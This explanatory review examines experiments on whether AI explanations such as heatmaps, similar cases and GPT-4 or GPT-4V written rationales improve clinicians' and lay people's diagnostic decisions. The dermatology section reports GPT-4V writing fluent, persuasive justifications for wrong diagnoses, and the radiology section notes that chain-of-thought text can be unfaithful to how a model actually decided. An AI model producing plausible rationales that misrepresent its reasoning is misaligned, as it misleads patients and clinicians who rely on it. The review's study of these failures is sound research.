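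Individual results varied widely. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model on every image in both stages. Some participants became less accurate when they saw explanations, and neither age, clinical experience nor earlier opinions about AI predicted which ones.

Only participants' later opinions of the explanations were related to the change in error. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to have improved (a correlation of -0.74 between agreement that they were helpful and the change in error). This finding comes from ten people and a search through many possible factors. If it held more widely, a hospital could let each clinician decide whether to see explanations, but other evidence is against it. Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Nagendran and colleagues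 that found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. In the X-ray experiment with boxes and typical examples, the type of explanation changed physicians' accuracy but had no clear effect on how useful they found the advice.

Explanations made the participants slightly more confident in their estimates, but did not make them trust the model more. After the study, their average comfort with using machine learning for this task in their own practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. Some wrote that the explanations were confusing or that the model did not judge images as a clinician would. The participants had not been trained to estimate a foetus's age by eye, so these results may not apply to their usual work.

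### Why a review found mostly good results

These experiments seem to conflict with a large review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The review found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of a model's output on medical images. Thirty-four explicitly measured the effect on decisions or diagnostic accuracy. Of these, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

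The choice of baseline explains much of the conflict. The review accepted comparisons with either clinicians without any AI or clinicians with unexplained predictions. When the comparison is with clinicians without AI, as in the study of anaesthetists, the predictions may account for the whole gain. In one of the review's examples, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with predictions and heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. The review cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but 5.2 of the 6 percentage points came from the predictions, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmaps, 31% were changes for the worse.

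The same problem affects new studies outside imaging. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians each predicted the outcomes of ten lung cancer patients, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP scores. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would be brought under control rose from 57% to 65%, but they never saw the model's predictions without the SHAP scores.

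At least three studies in the review compared predictions that came with explanations to predictions alone, and none found a significant improvement in accuracy. One was the study of neurosurgeons. In an orthopaedic study, 16 readers did no better when researchers added coloured heatmaps to the predictions. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians did worse as researchers added more detail, going from a confidence score to a map of the tumour and then to a more elaborate map. Ud Din and colleagues also mention an experiment they left out of the review because people had designed its explanations by hand. Its 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

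Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases the model had misclassified or by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions. Two of the six reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Two out of six is much less encouraging than 23 out of 34, though six studies are too few to estimate how often explanations do harm.

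One of the two harmful results is also uncertain. Ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, but the review describes this in one place as the rate for deliberately misclassified cases and in another as the rate for the model's predictions in general. Following 86% of wrong predictions would be severe over-reliance, while following 86% of all predictions could be reasonable if the model was accurate.

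A count of studies also gives small, weak ones as much influence as large, careful ones. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and one that reported better accuracy had four. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. They describe diagnostic results for three of the eight (the neurosurgery study, the breast cancer study and a trial in a working emergency department), and none showed that explanations improved accuracy. In the emergency department trial, 45 physicians saw an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while they read real patients' X-rays for COVID-19, and they did not change their diagnoses. However, another study of real patients, at three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis, so the emergency department result may not hold everywhere.

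Clinicians thought much better of the explanations than these results would suggest. They found the explanations useful for their work in 20 of the 22 studies that explicitly measured this, and the explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33. But one of the better studies tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of model output and found that they often overestimated how well they had understood the output. In an eye-tracking study, physicians did not look at the explanations any more closely when the model's advice was unsafe.

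### What separates the good results from the bad ones

The table compares the experiments that included enough detail to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. It also includes the experiment that compared boxes and typical examples.

| Experiment | Compared with predictions alone? | Share of wrong or biased predictions | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
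| Heatmaps for respiratory failure (Jabbour and colleagues) | Yes | Half | No significant protection from biased models |
| Feature lists for antidepressants (Jacobs and colleagues) | Yes | One third | No significant change |
| Marks on chest X-rays (Gaube and colleagues) | Yes | None | Internal and emergency doctors more accurate |
| Similar images for foetal age (Nicolson and colleagues) | Yes | Not fixed; the model was off by 9.4 days on average | No significant change on average, large differences between people |
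| Boxes or typical examples for chest X-rays | No | One quarter | Boxes better than examples when the advice was right |

Adding explanations to predictions produced a clear gain only in the experiment with no wrong predictions. That gain could shrink or reverse with a model that makes mistakes, as in the worked example of 100 cases.

The source of the explanation also matters. In both experiments with marked X-rays, the marks for correct advice reflected what expert readers knew about the image, so they gave less experienced doctors additional medical information. A heatmap calculated from the model adds no such information, and if the model relies on the wrong part of the image, a faithful heatmap will highlight that part. Good results with marks that experts have drawn or checked are therefore not good evidence that automatic heatmaps help.

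The breast cancer study is the clearest case of explained predictions leading to worse decisions than simpler output from the same kind of system. The clinicians also found the more detailed versions harder to understand. The extra detail may have distracted them, as the visible weights seemed to distract participants in the apartment price study, but the breast cancer study didn't test this.

The two studies that reported a safety benefit gave clinicians something to weigh against the model's answer. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 readers saw similar cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such explanations work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted region. They also see promise in explanations that refer to concepts clinicians already use,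 such as anatomical landmarks. In one study of prostate scans, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly and detected lesions no better with them. In another, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with an interactive explanation based on medical concepts.

These are reasonable ideas to test next, but the evidence for them is limited. Typical examples did worse than boxes when the advice was right, and similar images made no significant difference to the average estimate of foetal age. The largest study in the review with results favouring example-based explanations had 118 participants. They preferred altered images, which showed what would have changed the prediction, over two kinds of attribution. But the participants were not medical experts and all of them saw an explanation, so the study cannot show whether altered images would help a doctor more than the prediction alone.

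## Written explanations by language models, for doctors and for the public

A heatmap leaves the reader to guess why the model coloured an area. A language model can give the reason in plain sentences, for instance that a mole looks suspicious because its border is irregular. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that non-experts can use AI-powered search engines to identify skin diseases, and that these engines often use language models to explain the prediction.

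### How a written rationale differs from an attribution

Attribution scores come from a calculation on the model they explain. They may measure the wrong thing, but a developer can repeat the calculation and check it. A language model writes a rationale by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. This process doesn't check the text against the calculation that led to the diagnosis, so the rationale can give a reason that played no part in the diagnosis.

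Sometimes one model makes the prediction and a different model then writes the rationale. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, trained image classifiers to diagnose skin conditions. They sent each image and its diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images and text, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V could describe the skin in the photograph but couldn't report what the classifier had relied on, because it had no access to the classifier's workings. It wrote reasons for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

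In a chain-of-thought explanation, a model writes out its reasoning step by step before giving its answer. The reasoning can influence the answer, because the model uses its earlier words to produce later ones. But the text may still omit the factor that decided the answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this format with radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They acknowledge earlier research that found models' explanations unfaithful to their decisions, and therefore of little help in checking how a model reasoned.

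An unfaithful rationale can still be useful because it makes claims about the patient that a reader can check. A doctor can look at the border of a mole whether or not the classifier used it. But the reader has to know what an irregular border looks like and how much it matters. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by writing, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see.

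Three dermatologists scored each explanation for correctness and for how well it supported a diagnosis. These scores measure the explanations' plausibility, not their faithfulness to how the model reached its answer. Even these specialists showed only fair to moderate agreement (0.42 and 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

### Lay people judging moles

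In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, 623 people without medical training took a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two, which is close to its usual accuracy.

Every participant saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. One group saw only that, while the others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or GPT-4V's written reasons. Some participants judged each photograph on their own and then again with the AI's help. The others saw the AI's output from the start and then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Only the first order recorded participants' answers before they saw the AI's output, so the changes in accuracy in the table come from roughly half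 the participants.

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | -14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | -15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | -17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | -21.1 | +7.7 |

Across all the groups, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The formats that helped the most when the AI was right also hurt the most when it was wrong, so they seem to have made people more willing to agree with the AI without making them better at judging it.

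The size of this effect is uncertain. After adjusting for participants' age, gender and other characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimated that written reasons added 5.1 points to the gain from right predictions (95% interval -2.4 to 12.6) and 6.2 points to the loss from wrong ones (-1.3 to 13.7). Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, but the two combined are. The gap between the effects of right and wrong predictions was 11.3 points wider with written reasons than with the prediction alone (1.0 to 21.6). In a second analysis, the gap was only 4.8 points wider, though this was also significant. If the groups were of equal size, each row of the table is based on about 78 people, who each saw two wrong predictions.

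Written reasons can raise total accuracy even though they increase over-reliance, as in the earlier worked example. Taking the table at face value, they do better than the prediction alone when the classifier's accuracy p satisfies

$$4.8\,p>6.5\,(1-p),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{6.5}{11.3}\approx 0.58$$

Because the classifier was right 83% of the time, the written reasons led to more correct answers overall. Over 100 photographs, they would produce about four more correct answers where the classifier was right and about one more wrong answer where it was wrong. They could still do more harm than good if the extra wrong answer meant ignoring a melanoma.

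The AI mainly helped people avoid false alarms and did little to help them find melanomas. Averaged over the four formats, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on ordinary moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas (95% interval -1.2 to 2.3).

Lay people also had trouble telling good written reasons from bad ones. When the classifier was right but the dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, written reasons improved accuracy by about 11 points more than heatmaps did and about 9 points more than similar images. Participants reached the right answer through poor reasons that could just as easily have supported a wrong one. When the classifier was wrong, written reasons also made people's confidence a less reliable sign of whether they were right.

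Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent written explanation is persuasive because it takes less effort to follow than a heatmap or a comparison of images. Their experiment didn't test this idea. To support it, they cite work from outside healthcare by Kim and colleagues (2025) on trust in language models.

*Nature Medicine* published the final version of the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The detailed figures here are from the preprint. The journal abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, reports the same numbers of participants and the same contrast between lay people and doctors, but no effect sizes. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that wrong predictions hurt lay people's accuracy more than right ones helped it, which matches the preprint.

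### Did the doctors resist the AI's errors?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' experience, each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs, without the patient's history or an examination. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Most photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash), Lyme disease, or a lymphoma that affects the skin. The researchers again selected the photographs so that the AI was right about 79% of the time. On the full test data, its balanced accuracy for the four conditions was only 48%.

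When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any type of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them, and Zewe reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors. However, only 11.5% of the physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right without AI. If they did about as well on the photographs the AI got wrong, copying every wrong diagnosis would have lowered their accuracy by only about 11.5 percentage points. The lay people, who were right about 70% of the time, could lose much more. If the groups were equal in size, about 19 physicians per type of explanation answered first without AI, and each saw two or three wrong predictions. Each group would therefore have given only five or six correct answers on those photographs without AI.

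Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a physician looks at a Lyme disease rash and types "psoriasis", then sees the AI's wrong suggestion of pityriasis rosea and changes the answer to match. The physician has adopted the AI's error, but both answers score zero. A proper test of resistance would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. The mole task did not have this problem, because anyone who switched from a right answer to a wrong one had switched to the AI's answer.

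Xu and colleagues did try to measure deference directly. They called participants deferential if they got every photograph wrong on which the AI was wrong. But people can also get those photographs wrong without any help from the AI. If a physician has an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph and ignores the AI completely, the probability of missing two such photographs is

$$(1-0.115)^2\approx 0.78$$

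The measure would therefore label most physicians deferential even if none had looked at the AI's suggestions. For a layperson who is right 70% of the time, the same calculation gives only 0.09.

This weakness affects two of the study's other findings. Without AI, deferential lay people had been less accurate than the rest (65.8% compared with 72.5%). The researchers take this as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but the measure tends to select less accurate people anyway. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). But if the students knew less dermatology than the physicians, their share would have been higher even if they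 relied on the AI no more.

The physicians were also reluctant to follow the AI when it was right. With its help, their first-choice accuracy rose to about 33%, but copying the AI would have given them about 80% on the four main conditions. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, compared with 16% without AI. Many apparently kept their own first choice and listed the AI's suggestion below it. A physician who always does this will rarely replace a correct first choice with a wrong prediction, but will also rarely use a correct prediction to fix a wrong first choice.

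The physicians' first-choice accuracy rose least with written reasons, by 17.7 points, compared with 21.0 with similar images, 21.6 with heatmaps and 25.8 with the prediction alone. The difference between written reasons and the prediction alone could be due to chance (95% interval -4.4 to 20.7). Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, which is true of the averages but is not an established effect.

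Written reasons may have helped physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. That could be useful, since a doctor who knows a diagnosis is doubtful can refer the patient to a specialist. But the result comes from a small group and needs repeating.

Other evidence suggests that doctors do accept wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by Groh and colleagues in which primary care physicians used an AI that was right only 47% of the time. The gap in the physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin widened, perhaps because they were more likely to accept wrong suggestions in cases they found difficult. Xu and colleagues had trained their own classifiers to perform similarly on light and dark skin. With their AI, the gap narrowed from 4.5 to 2.7 points for physicians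 and from 3.2 to 1.7 for lay people, but neither change was statistically significant.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

According to the preprint's abstract, people did worse when the AI was wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. The results in the paper are weaker. Lay people who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion were 0.5 points more accurate in their final answers than those who saw it first (95% interval -1.7 to 2.6). Physicians who answered first were 2.0 points less accurate in their final answers (-9.1 to 5.0 for the difference). Both differences could easily be due to chance.

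The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI's diagnosis came first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points for lay people and by 19 points for physicians who saw written reasons. Neither increase was statistically significant, and the measure of deference has the weakness described above. The abstract of the journal version makes only the more cautious claim that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

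The two groups differed in more than the order of their answers. People who had started on their own could see the AI's output when they gave their final answer, while the others could not.

Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2015 trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues. General practitioners diagnosed patients more accurately when a computer suggested possibilities before they had formed a hypothesis, but later suggestions helped little. Doctors who commit to a diagnosis early may therefore be less likely to accept correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

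### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues got a better result for written explanations. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and gave each of them 20 cases from a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from the list of options that the quiz gives its readers.

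The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three types of advice from GPT-4. The standard answer gave one diagnosis, with little or no reasoning. The second type listed five possible diagnoses from most to least likely, with a short justification for each. The third was a chain-of-thought explanation, which averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the standard answer. GPT-4 produced each type separately, so its diagnosis of the same patient could differ from one type to another.

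| Advice | Radiologists | How often GPT-4 was right | Change in accuracy compared with no advice (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (-1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (-4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

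The ranges in the last column show how the figure varied depending on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those given the standard answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues believe this is because the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's mistakes.

Their data do not support that explanation well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard answer. They also followed correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning contained errors, compared with 91% when it was sound. If they had used the reasoning to judge the diagnosis, errors in it should have stopped some of them from following it. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves, but the researchers did not ask for their answer before showing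 them the advice.

A rough calculation shows where the 7.2 points came from. Step-by-step advice was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and radiologists followed it at least 90.8% of the time in those cases. The standard answer was right in 15, and they followed it at most 90.1% of the time. The shares of all cases that radiologists got right by agreeing with correct advice were therefore

$$\frac{16}{20}\times 0.908\approx 0.726\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{15}{20}\times 0.901\approx 0.676$$

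for step-by-step reasoning and the standard answer respectively. At least 5 of the 7.2 points thus came from cases in which the advice was right, which leaves about 2 points at most for rejecting wrong advice. Part of the advantage arose simply because GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of better advice in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning still multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.65 compared with the standard answer (95% interval 1.10 to 2.49), which is the best evidence that the format itself made a difference. Second, they kept only the cases in which all three types of advice were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, and radiologists were right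 94% of the time with it and 96% with the list of five.

The researchers object that the second analysis leaves out the cases in which the advice mattered most. It also has fewer cases, so it might miss a real effect. But in the cases it leaves out, one group received better advice than another, which makes them a poor basis for comparing formats. The main result is also fragile because the advantage over the standard answer was no longer significant after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills (p = 0.081).

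Radiologists shown a list of five possible diagnoses usually followed the first one even when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where this happened, the correct diagnosis was second. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because a list of alternatives might be expected to make doctors think more broadly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else, but that would not explain why they passed over a correct diagnosis in second place. Another possible reason is that the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in more cases than the standard answer was, and the additional errors may have been harder to spot.

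GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a format could have raised the radiologists' scores just by making GPT-4's advice more convincing. Bansal and colleagues noticed this problem in earlier studies. The radiologists rated all three types of advice about equally helpful, even though their scores differed between formats.

Physicians diagnosing skin conditions gained least from written reasons, while radiologists gained most from step-by-step reasoning. In the skin experiment, GPT-4V wrote a few bullet points to justify another model's diagnosis, following instructions to give only reasons in its favour. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 worked through the patient's symptoms and scans before reaching a diagnosis, which may have given radiologists medical information they could use. Both experiments used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024, and newer models may make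 fewer mistakes or justify their mistakes more persuasively.

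## What to show a clinician who must decide whether to trust a prediction

Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning still had to work out whether its diagnosis was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the user check the answer with less effort than finding it alone. For a single decision, they think ease of checking matters more than whether the explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

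### Checking an answer instead of working it out

The main example is a maze. A person must decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI predicts that one does. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can quickly trace it and needs to solve the maze only if the path crosses a wall.

A short calculation shows how cheap the check has to be. Suppose a doctor needs time T to work out a case alone and time c to check the model's answer, and the model is right with probability p. If the check is perfectly reliable, the doctor spends c on every case and another T whenever the model is wrong. Checking therefore saves time if

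$$c+(1-p)\,T<T,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c<p\,T$$

If a doctor needs ten minutes to decide a case alone and the model is right 80% of the time, checking the prediction saves time on average only if it takes less than eight minutes. Perfect checking also makes the doctor more accurate. If the model is right with probability p and the doctor alone is right with probability h, the doctor who checks is right with probability p + (1 − p)h. Even a poor model can therefore help. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 10% of the time. With perfect checking, the person reaches 82%.

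Fok and Weld looked at 29 tasks from published experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not do better together. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, which may have influenced their decisions. The five successes were a maze task and four sets of questions with definite answers. The only clinical task, choosing treatment for sepsis, was among the failures.

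Medical predictions are often hard to check. Nobody can confirm in advance that a patient will deteriorate, and some of what determines the outcome may be missing from the patient's data. The user also needs enough knowledge to recognise a right answer. The lay people judging moles had little of this knowledge, which may be why poor written reasons persuaded them.

### What a clinician can check in four common explanations

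| Explanation | What the clinician can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap over the lower lung | Whether that part of the lung looks abnormal | Whether the abnormality is pneumonia, and whether the model missed something elsewhere |
| List of influential lab values | Whether the values are correct and recent | Whether together they justify the predicted risk |
| Similar past case | Whether this patient resembles someone with a confirmed diagnosis | Whether the patient resembles people with a different disease just as closely |
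| Cited guideline | Whether the guideline makes that recommendation and the patient meets its conditions | Whether the diagnosis behind the recommendation is right |

A heatmap is most like the path through the maze when the finding is small and hard to spot but easy to recognise. A radiologist who overlooked a nodule can look at the coloured region and judge the nodule directly. But a coloured region can't confirm that a scan is clear. Fok and Weld describe the same limitation in the maze, where a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.

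Heatmaps and lists of lab values can also reveal that the model used something irrelevant, such as a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. A model can reach a wrong answer from plausible evidence, so the explanation doesn't expose the error. And when a model reaches the correct answer from irrelevant evidence, the clinician may reject that answer and has to work out the case from scratch anyway. In the trial of deliberately biased models, even heatmaps that highlighted bones instead of lungs did not reliably help clinicians.

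Clinicians can judge lab values more easily if the screen also shows what is normal for comparable patients. Sheng and colleagues found that interfaces for clinicians often compare a patient with a group this way, which follows existing clinical practice.

A cited guideline comes closest to letting the clinician check the prediction directly, provided they have time to open it. The software can reduce the work by quoting the relevant passage and showing which of its conditions the patient meets. But if a language model supplied the citation, the clinician also has to check that the passage exists and is quoted accurately.

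### Similar cases

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) presents an explanation designed to help physicians check an AI's diagnosis. When the AI suggests a diagnosis for a chest X-ray, the screen shows four other X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it. These remind the physician what the disease looks like, so the physician can compare them with the patient's X-ray, but they don't describe how the AI reached its answer.

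The researchers tested this online with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, choosing from 14 options. They saw three X-rays without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and an optional heatmap, and three with the diagnosis and the four examples. The researchers picked X-rays so that the AI diagnosed two-thirds of them correctly. The last column of the table combines the two results in that proportion.

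| What physicians saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

With the examples, physicians were about 70% accurate on X-rays the AI got right, a figure Solomon and colleagues report as overall accuracy. The advantage over showing the diagnosis alone is uncertain, since the 95% intervals overlap (57% to 81% with the examples and 51% to 76% without). When the AI was wrong, the examples made no difference. Copying the AI every time would have given an overall accuracy of 67%, higher than physicians achieved with any type of help.

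The researchers suggest that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, because they were about as accurate as without it. But they got only 24% of those X-rays right without AI, so their accuracy, like that of the physicians diagnosing skin conditions, could not fall much. Physicians also made only about 69 decisions on wrong predictions with each type of help, too few to detect anything but a large improvement.

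Physicians who had little confidence in their answer were right about 30% of the time with the examples, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the heatmap. This suggests that examples may be most useful to physicians who are unsure, but the groups were small and the paper reports no statistical test of the difference.

One weakness of the design is that every example shows the disease the AI has suggested. Fok and Weld discuss a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They expect that showing a path to one exit would not help much, because the person needs to compare paths to all three. Similarly, a physician deciding between a collapsed lung and fluid around the lung may need to see examples of both. The experiment did not test this. Physicians would have more images to read, and the software would have to choose sensible alternative diagnoses.

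### Confidence, and a model that sometimes abstains

A confidence score takes almost no time to read, but it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right:

$$P(\text{prediction is correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c$$

A model's stated confidence should match how often it is correct, so predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. A hospital can test this by grouping past predictions by confidence and calculating the share that were correct in each group. It has to repeat the test when its patients or equipment change.

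A calibrated score helps clinicians judge whether the model is more likely to be right than they are. Fok and Weld think researchers should assess reliance by that standard. Most trials instead count every wrong prediction a person follows as over-reliance, even if the model is almost always right.

The experiments with beer reviews and logic questions support showing the model's confidence, since adding explanations brought no significant improvement over confidence alone. But an uncalibrated score can mislead. In the 2022 experiment with boxes on X-rays, the confidence levels were random numbers, but they still seem to have influenced how physicians used the advice. Even a score that is well calibrated over all patients can mislead, because the model can still be overconfident about a particular group, such as patients over 80.

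A model can also give no prediction when its confidence is low, as some of the clinicians in Toronto wanted. Suppose a model has high confidence in 70 of 100 cases and gets 95% of them right, and has low confidence in the other 30 and gets 60% right. On its own, it would get 84.5 of the 100 right. If it leaves the 30 low-confidence cases to a doctor who gets 80% of them right, and the doctor follows it on the rest, the total rises to 90.5. If the doctor gets only half of the 30 right, the total is 81.5, which is lower than the model's total on its own.

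Abstaining therefore improves accuracy in this example only if doctors are right more than 60% of the time on the cases left to them. They may not be, because cases that are hard for a model may be hard for people too. Without AI, the physicians in Solomon and colleagues' study were right on only 24% of the X-rays the AI got wrong, compared with 45% of those it got right. The software should also show clearly that it has abstained, because a clinician could take the absence of an alert to mean that the patient is well.

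### Warnings that a patient is unusual

A model may give a high-confidence prediction for a patient unlike anyone in its training data. Software can look for such patients by measuring how far their data lie from the training cases, then warn the clinician. Fok and Weld compare knowing when a model may fail to an experienced photographer's knowledge of a camera. Automatic exposure usually works but can fail in snow, so the photographer overrides it when the scene is white.

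The message about the unusual apartment led people to correct the price model more, which gives some support for using warnings. But the researchers wrote the message themselves, the oddity was obvious, and the participants were lay people. None of the clinician studies described so far tested automatic warnings of this kind.

The main drawback of flagging patients who are unlike the training data is false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients are truly unlike the training data, and the software flags 18 of them along with 5% of the others. It will produce 67 warnings, of which 49 are false. Clinicians who see mostly false warnings may start to ignore them all. The warnings also can't catch errors on patients who resemble the training data. For example, a model could mistake old age for pneumonia even if it was trained on many old people, and the software would probably not flag those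 patients.

### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

Cognitive forcing designs try to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with lay people who were choosing ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

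There is weaker clinical evidence for asking clinicians for their own judgment before showing them the prediction. Xu and colleagues found that the order made no reliable difference to final accuracy, and the trial with general practitioners suggests that doctors who commit to a judgment early may reject correct suggestions.

Fok and Weld point out that forcing people to reflect takes time and effort, and argue that explanations people can check would reduce both. They also discuss software that presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one, so the user has to weigh the options to reach a decision. One small study in the review of medical imaging reported a safety benefit from showing clinicians evidence on both sides. Such designs suit a planned biopsy better than an emergency, and a hospital could use them only for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

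### Facts about the model's testing and failures

A clinician who knows what kinds of mistakes a model makes can decide which predictions to check. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that rarely raises a false alarm. Its user can accept positive predictions and use the time saved to check the negative ones. The advice given to the pathologists about the mildest grade of prostate cancer similarly showed when the assistant's suggestion needed extra attention.

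A warning about a model's errors in a particular group of patients is probably most useful beside the predictions it applies to. An overall accuracy figure in a manual doesn't help a doctor decide about a patient with a rare condition. If the model often misses pneumonia in people with heart failure, the warning should appear when such a patient gets a low score. The hospital needs enough test results for each group to support these warnings, and has to update the warnings when the model changes.

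According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), a rule published in October 2026 removes the US requirement that certified health-record software support model cards, which are standard summaries of facts about a predictive tool. The rule also removes related requirements for documentation and annual reviews. Hospitals that want this information may have to ask for it when they buy the software.

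### Should hospitals rely on validation instead?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor or patient about an individual decision. When a heatmap doesn't show what the model used within the coloured area, doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have used themselves. The researchers therefore recommend validating the model by testing how well it performs, including on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data. They still consider explanations useful for finding faults and auditing models.

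A doctor can't tell from validation results whether the prediction for a particular patient is right. If a model is right about 95% of patients, this patient may still be among the other 5%. An explanation helps only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong and the doctor notices. Experiments with clinicians give little evidence that this happens with heatmaps and feature lists. Results for narrower groups of patients, calibrated confidence and explanations that doctors can check are all more informative about an individual patient than an overall accuracy figure is.

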